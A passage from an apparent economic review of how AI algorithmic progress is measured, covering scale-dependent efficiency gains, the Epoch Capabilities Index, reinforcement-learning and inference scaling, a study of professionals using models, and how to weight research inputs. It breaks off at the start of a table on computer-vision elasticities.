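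Most of the savings were small. Rescaling the network's internal signals before each layer's calculation rather than after it cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, cut it by a factor of 1.67. A newer way of encoding the order of the tokens cut it by 1.44, and a newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, by 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

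Multiplying these factors together also overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 improvements at once, the product of the separate savings predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. Between a pre-transformer model and a modern one, the predicted difference was 21.7-fold and the measured difference was 7.9-fold. They attribute the gap to old parts fitting badly into new designs. A 1908 engine would perform worse in a modern car than in its original one, so swapping parts one by one exaggerates what each part contributed.

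The study used published estimates for improvements that are hard to test in such small models: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gives 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Why scale matters

The gap might close if some inventions save a larger share of compute in larger runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, and it was a standard design for language models before the transformer. The models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and each design had its own tuning of the learning rate. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law in compute to the best runs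 of each design:

| Design | Exponent on compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The improvements made to the transformer after 2017 barely changed the slope, but the step from LSTM to transformer did. To convert this into compute, set the two reducible losses equal and solve for the compute that the LSTM needs:

(LSTM compute)/(transformer compute) ∝ (transformer compute)^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

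The exponent on the right is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the reducible loss fell from 3.4 to 2.5. Extrapolating to 2017 compute budgets gives an advantage of about 77-fold, close to the 60-fold that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Ho and colleagues for the same transition.

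The correction of the balance between parameters and data, from the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to that of Hoffmann and colleagues, also matters more at larger scale. The two rules agree fairly well at the sizes in the Kaplan study and diverge beyond them. For the leading models of 2023, which by their trend used about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the total gain as follows:

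| Change | Gain in A | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All gains independent of scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore make up 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain. The remaining gap to 22,000-fold is a factor of 6.5, which Gundlach and colleagues suggest could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in the exponents.

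The 3,360-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list the same result as 2.5-fold a year, which matches a calculation over nine years, the period behind the 22,000-fold figure. Progress was slower for small runs. The 76-fold total is equivalent to about 1.5-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues think the whole gain could be only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 operations. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have gained 32-fold in a decade.

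The reconstruction extrapolates about 65,000-fold in compute, from the largest transformer in the experiments, which used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations by the 6ND rule, to the 2023 budget. The equally good fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei compared already diverged widely at 300 times the largest compute in the data. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter in each direction, holding the loss at 10^16 operations fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or from about 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. Scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain across this range.

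Two further weaknesses affect the size of the individual shares. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. The rebalancing figure of 3.7-fold also relies on the original Chinchilla constants, and it falls to about 2.3-fold with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted. The main finding would hold under both corrections unless better tuning closed most of the gap in slopes.

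### The choice of yardstick

When algorithmic progress depends on scale, the growth rate of A depends on the baseline it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who discovers nothing new and trains ever larger transformers with the same mixture-of-experts recipe. If the developer's compute grows about fourfold a year, as it has for leading developers, the recipe's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale. The recipe's advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2-fold, so its growth rate against that baseline is zero.

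The measured saving also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. With the fitted constants above, an LSTM would need about 3,600 times the compute to match a modern transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations. But a transformer would need about a 365th of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The first factor is about ten times the second, whereas the two would be equal if progress were scale-free. The smaller factor is the relevant one for studying catch-up progress, meaning how little compute newcomers need to repeat an old result, and the larger one for estimating how much the latest models gain from their algorithms.

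### Two toy models

Cunningham and colleagues use two simple formulas to show what is at stake. Write C for the capability of a model. The usual assumption is

C = A · T

so that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at any scale. At the other extreme,

C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Here a better algorithm is useful only if there is enough training compute to exploit it.

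| A | T | C = A · T | C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With T fixed at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 multiplies capability by 100 under the first formula and has no effect under the second. If AI systems took over algorithmic research while training compute stayed constant, their discoveries would directly make models more capable under the first formula, but under the second they would have no effect until someone built more computers.

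If the second formula is correct, a residual can also mislead. The algorithms are the same in the second and fourth rows, but an analyst who assumes the first formula and calculates A as C/T would see A rise from 10 to 1,000. The analyst would report a hundredfold improvement in algorithms that was entirely due to compute, and if research effort grew over the same years, would credit the researchers with it. Chan and colleagues accept that this kind of confusion would bias estimates of the returns to research effort upwards, and that the true returns with fixed compute would be lower.

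The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against the first formula, but Cunningham and colleagues go too far in writing that they show "conclusively" that it is wrong. The models had under 30 million parameters, and one change of architecture accounts for most of the effect. The second formula does not fit the results either, since transformers were already several times more efficient than LSTMs at the smallest scales tested. The measured relation lies between the two formulas, with an advantage that rises by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute.

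### Whether research would have gone elsewhere

Past algorithmic progress may have depended on scale because developers were looking for that kind of progress. Economists call it directed technical change when incentives shape the direction of research, for example when inventors focus on saving an input that has become expensive. Cunningham and colleagues apply the idea to AI. Companies that expected to have ten times more compute within two years had good reason to look for algorithms that would work well at that scale. They had little reason to look for methods that would help only with far more compute than that, and no way to test them. If compute had been fixed, researchers might have put the same effort into getting more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

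On this view, the slow progress at small scale is weak evidence of what is possible there. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well algorithms that survived a decade of scaling perform in small models, but nobody has measured what a decade of well-funded work on small models would have produced. AI could then continue to improve AI rapidly on fixed compute, but only after research had shifted toward small models.

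The argument is plausible but has no direct evidence yet, and a second observation by Gundlach and colleagues counts against it. An invention that helps mainly at large scale shows only a modest benefit in a small test, so researchers without much compute may fail to recognise the most important ideas. If the most valuable discoveries are of this kind, a limit on compute would slow the search for them as well as reduce their value. Redirecting research would help only if comparable gains can be found at small scale.

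### Better data or better algorithms

The word "algorithms" may also mislead, since the residual includes the choice of training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that better data accounts for most of the estimated progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, his argument covers both the filtering of web text before pre-training and the large sums developers spend on data for post-training. Patel and Han (2026) make a similar claim about pre-training in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*.

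The estimate by Ho and colleagues cannot separate better algorithms from better data, because their formula treats a model that learns more from each token the same as a model trained on better tokens. Their breakdown assigns far more of the algorithmic gain to data efficiency than to parameter efficiency. Between the neural networks of 2012 and GPT-2, for instance, data efficiency accounts for about 22 per cent of the total improvement and parameter efficiency for about 3 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues mention this result as a reason to think that a shortage of data will not hold AI back, because algorithms are learning more from each token. The result does not support that conclusion if the gain came from better text.

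Direct comparisons of data sets suggest that data plays a smaller role in pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large 2024 study that trained models on old and new collections of web text, using 10^20 to 10^22 operations. The newest collection's creators claimed that it improved efficiency tenfold, but most of the older ones were within a factor of three of each other. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of three is about a seventh of a factor of 3,360, so better web text alone would not account for most of the historical gain in pre-training. These comparisons do not cover post-training data, which could matter much more for estimates of the whole development process.

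The distinction affects the production function because better data and better algorithms require different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text probably gives a one-time gain, since developers can remove the worst pages only once. Developers can keep buying post-training data, and AI systems may be able to produce more of it. Growth in A would then partly reflect data purchases, and a study that counts only researchers and experimental compute as inputs would attribute to them progress that came from the purchased data.

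## Converting loss into capability

Scaling laws and the pre-training estimates of A measure a model by its loss, but people use models for tasks such as writing working code, summarizing a contract accurately, or running an experiment unsupervised. To value an improvement in loss, we need to know how it affects performance on these tasks.

The same reduction in loss can improve a model's capability by very different amounts, depending on the starting loss. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If the model's average loss per step is 0.20, it completes the task e^(−20 × 0.20), or 1.8 per cent, of the time. Cutting the loss to 0.15 raises the success rate to 5 per cent. Cutting it from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the success rate from 14 to 37 per cent.

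Loss is an average that weights every token equally, but a few tokens may decide whether an answer is right. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting the connecting words in a worked sum, without getting more sums right. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) criticises average loss for this equal weighting. It also reports that models trained with the same compute on different data performed differently on two tests of reasoning and common sense, so compute alone does not determine task scores.

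### Predicting tasks from loss

Researchers usually predict task performance in two stages. They fit loss to parameters and data, then fit each task's score to loss, often with an S-shaped curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on the second stage. After the usual transformations, a straight line fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others the score stays flat over a wide range of scales and then jumps. According to Lourie and colleagues' 2026 review of small-scale experiments, smoother scoring removes some but not all of this irregularity.

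Some of the failures come from averaging the loss over tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted curve with a neural network that takes the losses on individual tokens as input, and reports predictions 44 per cent better than the standard S-shaped curves across 66 tasks. Task performance is therefore more predictable than it appears from average loss alone. However, such a network does not give economists an exponent to use in a production function.

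Loss does track capability among models that share the same pre-training data. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which such models had the same capabilities when they had the same loss, even if they differed in size, architecture or tokenizer. Loss is therefore a reasonable stand-in for capability within a single scaling experiment. It is a much weaker one for comparing the models of 2019 with those of 2026, because developers changed their training text as well as their algorithms. A developer who adds more code to the mixture may get a model that programs better but has no lower loss on Wikipedia, and an estimate of A based on that loss would miss the gain.

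### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another approach is to leave loss out and measure tasks directly. A single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score) soon becomes useless for this because new models reach the top of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s:

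expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of results. This works because different benchmarks have been run on some of the same models. If those models score lower on one benchmark than on another, the gap shows how much harder it is. A chain of such overlaps connects old, easy benchmarks to new ones.

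The scores determine neither the zero point nor the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every C and every d leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

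| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point ECI gain adds 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other. An ECI gain is therefore of little use for predicting improvement on a particular task without knowing that task's difficulty and slope.

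### How the index moves with compute

Epoch AI calculates the ECI without using compute data, so any relation between the two is an empirical finding. Cunningham and colleagues regress the ECI on the natural logarithm of training compute across models and get a slope of about 6.5. Tripling compute therefore adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7.1 points, and doubling it adds 4.5. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to a 22-fold increase in compute. Tripling A would also add 7.1 points if better algorithms helped by the same factor at every scale, but the evidence on LSTMs and transformers contradicts that assumption.

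The slope of 6.5 may be too steep. Larger runs and better algorithms arrived together, so the slope from a regression across all models includes some of the gain from algorithms. In the paper behind the index, Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, each built with a single recipe. Their average slope was 0.168 in the paper's original units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. One original unit equals about 24 ECI points, so the slope is about 4.0 on the ECI scale, with a range of 2.9 to 4.8 across the three generations.

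That figure is probably biased in the other direction. The Llama 2 models, for example, were all trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the larger ones used more compute only because they had more parameters. A developer who increased parameters and data together would get more from the same compute.

As with loss, the choice of slope determines how much progress is left for algorithms to explain. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 original units a year, or about 13 ECI points. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the accounts look like this:

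| ECI points per unit of natural log | Points from tripling compute | Points a year from compute growth | Points a year left for algorithms | Implied growth in A per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (same recipe) | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 5.9-fold |
| 6.5 (all models) | 7.1 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 1.7-fold |

The top row reproduces the roughly sixfold growth in A that Ho and colleagues report. The steeper slope implies much slower algorithmic progress over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues instead combine a slope of 6.5 with a threefold annual rise in A, taken from pre-training loss. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, this implies a gain of 17 points a year, which is above the 13-point average but close to the 16 points a year in Ho and colleagues' data after April 2024.

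### Why the elasticity depends on the scale

The 6.5 is an elasticity only if capability is defined as e^ECI, the exponential of the index, as Cunningham and colleagues define it. One per cent more compute then raises capability by 6.5 per cent. The figure is so large because of this definition. If Epoch AI had placed its two anchor models 10 points apart instead of 20, the same models would have given an elasticity of 3.25.

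Time horizons are easier to interpret. The research organisation METR defines an AI system's time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the system completes with a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability score, the ECI (R² = 0.85). By their formula, each extra ECI point lengthens the time horizon by about 17 per cent.

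| Measure of capability | Rise from 1% more compute, at 6.5 ECI points per log unit |
|---|---|
| e^ECI | 6.5% |
| Time horizon | 1.0% |
| The ECI itself, for a model at 150 | 0.04% |

All three rows describe the same improvement in the same models. The choice of unit doesn't affect a calculation of whether AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, as long as the effect of capability on research is measured in the same unit, because the units then cancel. But it would be misleading to quote the 6.5 alone or compare it with an elasticity from another field.

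### Narrow and broad capabilities

A single index also assumes that models improve at everything together. Ho and colleagues treat this as a useful simplification and report exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think theirs lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark in two would in effect double its weight. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

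A research production function should distinguish skills that help to improve AI from skills that the rest of the economy pays for, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow and broad capabilities. Programs can quickly check whether a new training procedure runs faster, so AI systems can practise that kind of work easily, but programs can't check a business plan this way. Better algorithms might therefore keep raising narrow capabilities after broad ones had stalled for lack of suitable data. The index would still rise, at a rate that depended on its mix of benchmarks, but it would understate progress in narrow capabilities and overstate it in broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues admit that the boundary is less clear in practice, since mathematics and most programming are also easy to check and advances in narrow capabilities may improve broad ones.

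### Reinforcement learning

Pre-training scaling laws do not cover reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. Progress in reinforcement learning means a higher pass rate (the share of problems solved) rather than a lower loss on text. Cunningham and colleagues note that most scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain unpublished.

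*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) is one of the exceptions. With Z for the compute spent on reinforcement learning, its formula for the pass rate p is

p = p₀ + (p_max − p₀) / (1 + (Z_mid/Z)^h)

where p₀ is the starting pass rate, p_max the ceiling, Z_mid the compute at which the model is halfway between them, and h the steepness. Suppose the pass rate starts at 20 per cent, the ceiling is 60 per cent and h is 1. Tripling compute from Z_mid raises the pass rate from 40 to 50 per cent, the next tripling takes it to 56, and the one after that to just under 59.

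For the paper's own training recipe, curves fitted to the early part of a run closely matched the final result. The paper also found that some methods that perform better with little compute end up worse with a lot.

Other researchers use a simpler law, in which each tripling of compute adds the same number of percentage points to the pass rate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that both forms explain, on average, over 99 per cent of the variation within the range of the data. Forecasts for mathematics were highly reliable up to about twice the compute, but those for coding and planning varied more. Most training runs stop well before the pass rate levels off, so they contain little information about the ceiling. The simple law can't hold indefinitely, since no model can solve more than 100 per cent of the problems.

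Outside language modelling, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in compute. Its results could help a developer set up a run, but they do not establish how much reinforcement learning is equivalent to a given amount of pre-training. Without that conversion rate, analysts cannot simply add the two kinds of compute to get T.

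### Compute spent at the time of use

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by running it for longer. The model may write out more of its reasoning, or produce many attempts from which a program selects the best. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examined several such techniques. As a rule of thumb, each can reduce training compute by about a factor of ten while increasing inference compute by somewhat more than a factor of ten, or the reverse.

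In a later article, Epoch AI turned the trade-off into a production function. If running twice as many copies of a model doubles the output, and a tenfold cut in training compute can be offset by 10^c times as much inference compute, then

output ∝ I × T^c

where I is the compute spent on running the model. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples the output, because there are twice as many copies and each is twice as productive. The formula holds only over a limited range, typically a few factors of ten. The range is much wider where a program can check the answers cheaply, because the developer can keep generating attempts until one passes.

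*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a measured example of inference compute substituting for training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a model trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 inference tokens to score 70 per cent. A second model, with a tenth of the training compute, needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. (MIRI describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold.) Smaller models do less arithmetic per token, so the increase in compute is smaller than the increase in tokens. If the second model had about a third of the parameters, as compute-optimal training would suggest, it would need about 4.5 times the inference compute.

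This makes A harder to measure from benchmark scores. Suppose a new model matches an older one with a tenth of the training compute but writes ten times as many tokens per answer. Counting only training compute would give a tenfold gain in efficiency, even though the cost has largely moved from the developer's training budget to the user's bill.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same trade-off to compare better AI researchers with more of them. They write effective AI labour as C^γ × K, where C is e^ECI and K is the inference compute used in research, and they put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Dividing a c of 1 to 2 by the slope of 6.5 gives these values. An extra ECI point then has the same effect as 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the AI researcher. With the same-recipe slope of 4.0, the range would be 28 to 65 per cent. They caution that the two inputs to γ come from studies of different tasks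 and different generations of models.

### An experiment with professionals

The measures so far come from models working alone on tests. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured how better models affect people's work. The study randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or no AI. They completed professional tasks, such as revising a financial report or analysing a marketing test, that took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 per task, and another $15 if expert graders gave the result at least 5 out of 7.

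Access to any model raised average base earnings per minute by 81 per cent, but that average gives heavy weight to people who finished very quickly. Average time per task fell by only about two minutes, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Task time fell by about 8 per cent for each year later that a model was released (p ≈ 0.04). To divide this gain between compute and algorithms, Merali ran a separate regression of task time on training compute, in which ten times the compute reduced the time by about 6 per cent. Compute grew roughly sixfold a year over the sample, so it would account for 4.8 percentage points of the 8.3 per cent annual reduction. Merali attributes 56 per cent of the gain to compute and 44 per cent to algorithmic progress, although the discussion section gives 58 and 42, which fits the arithmetic better.

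The experiment cannot support a split this precise. The compute estimate has a standard error almost as large as the estimate (p ≈ 0.31). Its 95 per cent interval runs from a 16 per cent fall in task time to a 6 per cent rise, so compute's share of the gain could be negative or more than 100 per cent.

Two biases, which work in opposite directions, add to the uncertainty. A reader of Merali's online summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, points out that the regression on compute alone, like the one for the ECI, captures some of the algorithmic gain and so exaggerates compute's share. The yearly trend includes the participants without AI and places them at November 2022, so part of the measured progress may be the difference between having an AI model and having none. The compute regression leaves these participants out, so subtracting its result from the yearly trend could count some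 of that difference as algorithmic progress.

The results on quality are more precise. On tasks that needed no outside tools, ten times the compute raised the grade of the models' unaided work by 0.51 points out of 7, and the best models scored above 6. People who worked without AI averaged 3.5, and those who used it averaged about 4.3, whether their model was weak or strong. The interval around that flat trend excludes a slope of 0.51, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two trends. Participants improved the drafts of weak models and made those of the strongest models worse. For this kind of work, an index of what models can do alone would overstate what their users gain.

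Even the gain in speed varies with the work. In an earlier experiment with 300 translators, Merali (2024) found that ten times the compute made them 12.3 per cent faster, about twice the later estimate, and the gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. In the 2025 study, task time fell by 10.7 per cent a year on analytical tasks. It fell by 4.8 per cent on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, participants had only a text chat with limited tool access. AI research involves many such steps and takes much longer than half an hour. Merali plans to repeat the experiment with machine-learning research projects that last several days.

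## Counting and weighting the inputs to research

Estimating the law of motion requires a series for research effort, R, to compare with the growth of A. Building that series requires knowing how fast each input is growing and how much weight to give it, but AI companies publish little about either the growth rates or the weights.

### What the companies have disclosed

Staff numbers are the easiest input to find. Cunningham and colleagues collect two estimates, one by Epoch AI for the leading laboratories in 2023–2025 and one by the economists Whitfill and Wu for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022–2024. In both, staff grew about two- to threefold a year. These estimates include all employees, so they overstate the growth in research staff at a company that hires salespeople faster than researchers.

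The best-known figure for experimental compute comes from subtracting the cost of final training runs from total spending on research and training compute. Epoch AI started with press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and charged $1 billion of research compute to that year's accounts, with the rest of the research cost spread over later years. Assuming a two-year spread, Epoch AI counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, for example, it multiplied the likely number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly rental price per chip. The final runs came to about $500 million, which leaves 90 per cent of the total for everything else. The spending totals come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast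 for the last quarter.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. From those documents, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Final runs therefore account for a minority of this spending even at companies with a small fraction of OpenAI's budget. The rest covers experiments, unreleased models and the generation of synthetic training text, the last of which is really spending on data. Chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the dollars spent.

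Growth in experimental compute is harder to establish. Cunningham and colleagues use growth in the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, as a proxy, but individual companies differ widely from that rate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was due to rise 1.8-fold, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives minimum estimates, based on the IPO prospectus, of Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use. These rose about fivefold, from $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026.

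Almost nothing is public about K, the inference compute used in research. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't separate it from training. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody can calculate the amount without the starting share. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of spending on data, and suggest piecing some together from the accounts of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. They treat data as improving the trained model directly, not as part of research effort. Data and research effort are hard to separate in a company's accounts, because staff pay and research compute both include work on data.

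### Why spending shares can serve as weights

Even an analyst with perfect growth figures would need the elasticity of R with respect to each input. Cunningham and colleagues obtain these elasticities from a standard result about cost-minimising firms.

Suppose a laboratory wants as much research effort as possible for its money. If the last dollar spent on chips brought in more effort than the last dollar spent on salaries, it would pay to rent more chips and employ fewer people. The laboratory should keep shifting money until the last dollar yields the same extra effort, m, wherever it goes. Write z_i for the quantity of input i and p_i for its price. The extra effort from one more unit of the input is then

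∂R/∂z_i = m · p_i

The elasticity is this quantity multiplied by z_i/R:

ε_i = (m/R) · p_i · z_i

Since m/R is the same for every input, each input's elasticity is proportional to what the laboratory spends on it. If doubling all the inputs doubles R, the elasticities add up to one, so each equals its input's share of spending, S_i. Assuming this doesn't restrict the model, because R is an index with no natural unit. If twice as many people and chips produce less than twice as much progress, the exponent λ accounts for the shortfall.

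Effort then grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by spending:

g_R = S_H · g_H + S_X · g_X + S_K · g_K

With inputs that triple in a year, the growth rates in this formula have to be logarithmic. Threefold growth is ln 3, or 1.10.

### A worked example

The listing documents of the two Chinese companies provide actual figures for the split between compute and staff. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Compute made up 75 per cent of the total at MiniMax and 72 per cent at Z.ai. Its true share of research spending must be somewhat higher, since the staff figures cover all employees.

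Take a laboratory that spends three quarters of its budget on compute and one quarter on staff. If its staff grows 2.5-fold a year and its compute 3.3-fold, then

g_R = 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 1.19 = 1.12

so research effort grows about 3.1-fold a year. With the weights reversed, it would grow 2.7-fold. The weights matter little here because the two inputs grow at similar rates, which is why Cunningham and colleagues feel able to assume threefold growth without knowing the shares.

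For inference compute, however, the result depends heavily on which date's spending shares are used as weights. Suppose a laboratory spends $999 million on staff and experiments and $1 million on running AI researchers, then raises its spending on AI researchers to $111 million, with all prices and other inputs unchanged. Weighted by the starting share of 0.1 per cent, this 111-fold increase adds half a per cent to research effort. Weighted by the final share of 10 per cent, it adds 60 per cent. The correct method, updating the shares continuously as they change, gives 11 per cent, the same as the increase in total spending. So even if OpenAI had published its spending shares for a single date, they would not have been enough to interpret its 100-fold figure.

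### When the shares mislead

The result assumes that a laboratory can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. Anthropic's prospectus indicates that it cannot do this for compute. Tom's Hardware quotes the prospectus as saying that the company has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with capacity ordered 12 to 18 months ahead. Such a company's last hour of chip time is worth more to it than the price it pays. If compute is 70 per cent of spending and its last dollar yields twice as much effort as the last dollar of salary, the elasticity of compute is 1.4/(1.4 + 0.3), or 82 per cent. A shortage of good researchers would lower the figure.

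Managers may also misjudge the value of their inputs, since nobody has measured it. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares would still show the company's beliefs about that value, which is useful when the company has private evidence. The shares leave out inputs that cost nothing, such as published papers and free software, which may matter a good deal.

The spending figures can also be inaccurate. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Epoch AI used leaked figures from press reports to put the company's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion for compute. The prospectus gave $12.65 billion and $7.33 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The earlier compute figure was only 7 per cent too low, but the remainder, which includes all staff costs, was $5.3 billion instead of $2.9 billion. The correction lowered compute's share of expenses from 70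 to 58 per cent.

### Whose researchers to count

If a laboratory with 1,000 researchers hires 1,000 more, a narrow count that covers only the laboratory doubles. If another 20,000 people elsewhere work on similar problems, a broad count that includes them rises by about 5 per cent, or not at all if the recruits came from that group. The choice between these counts can change the estimated returns to research effort more than any refinement of the weights.

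The inputs counted should match the output they are meant to explain. Ho and colleagues estimated the growth of A in pre-training from models built by many organisations, so the matching input is the effort of everyone whose ideas went into those models. Counting only one company's inputs suits a study of that company's progress only if the analyst can subtract what the company learned from others, which is difficult. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If this is true, counting only MiniMax's staff and chips would credit them with some of the results of Anthropic's research.

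Broad counts include people who contribute nothing. This is harmless if the irrelevant group grows at the same rate as the relevant one, because a constant proportion only changes the units. In AI the proportion has probably changed, since leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and few whole professions could grow that fast for long.

### Spending without a price index

An analyst could avoid counting inputs by starting from total research spending. Growth in spending is growth in prices plus growth in quantities, so

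g_R = g_spending − g_prices

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in other industries by dividing spending by wages. Doing the same for AI would be a serious error. Suppose a research budget triples in a year, with half of it spent on staff and half on compute, while wages rise by 10 per cent and the price of compute falls by 30 per cent. Dividing by wages gives a 2.7-fold increase in effort. Dividing by a price index that covers both inputs gives a 3.4-fold increase, because the same money now buys much more compute.

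No suitable index exists, so Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to build their own and publish it alongside their spending. For AI systems that do research, the index would also have to adjust for quality, because a dollar of inference buys more research when it runs a better model, even if the price of chip time hasn't changed.

### An estimate from computer vision

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* estimates the elasticities from research results, without assuming that firms choose their inputs well. It uses 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. Each model takes a photograph and either names the main object (image classification) or locates several objects (object detection).

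The study measures technology by the odds that a model is right, A = P/(1 − P), where P is its accuracy. A paper's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio between its model's odds and those of the earlier models that researchers at the time used as a baseline. If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent, the odds rise from 4 to 5.7, and the contribution is 0.35. The study then relates this contribution to the computing behind the model and the "human capital" of the paper's authors. It compares papers from the same year, whose authors could draw on the same published ideas.

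To measure human capital, it trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers. The network compressed the authors' track records into a single number and used it to predict citations and the standing of the journal or conference. On papers not used in training, this number accounted for over 55 per cent of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as the usual measures, such as earlier citations.

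| Task | Models | Elasticity to computing | Elasticity to human capital | Implied share of spending on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
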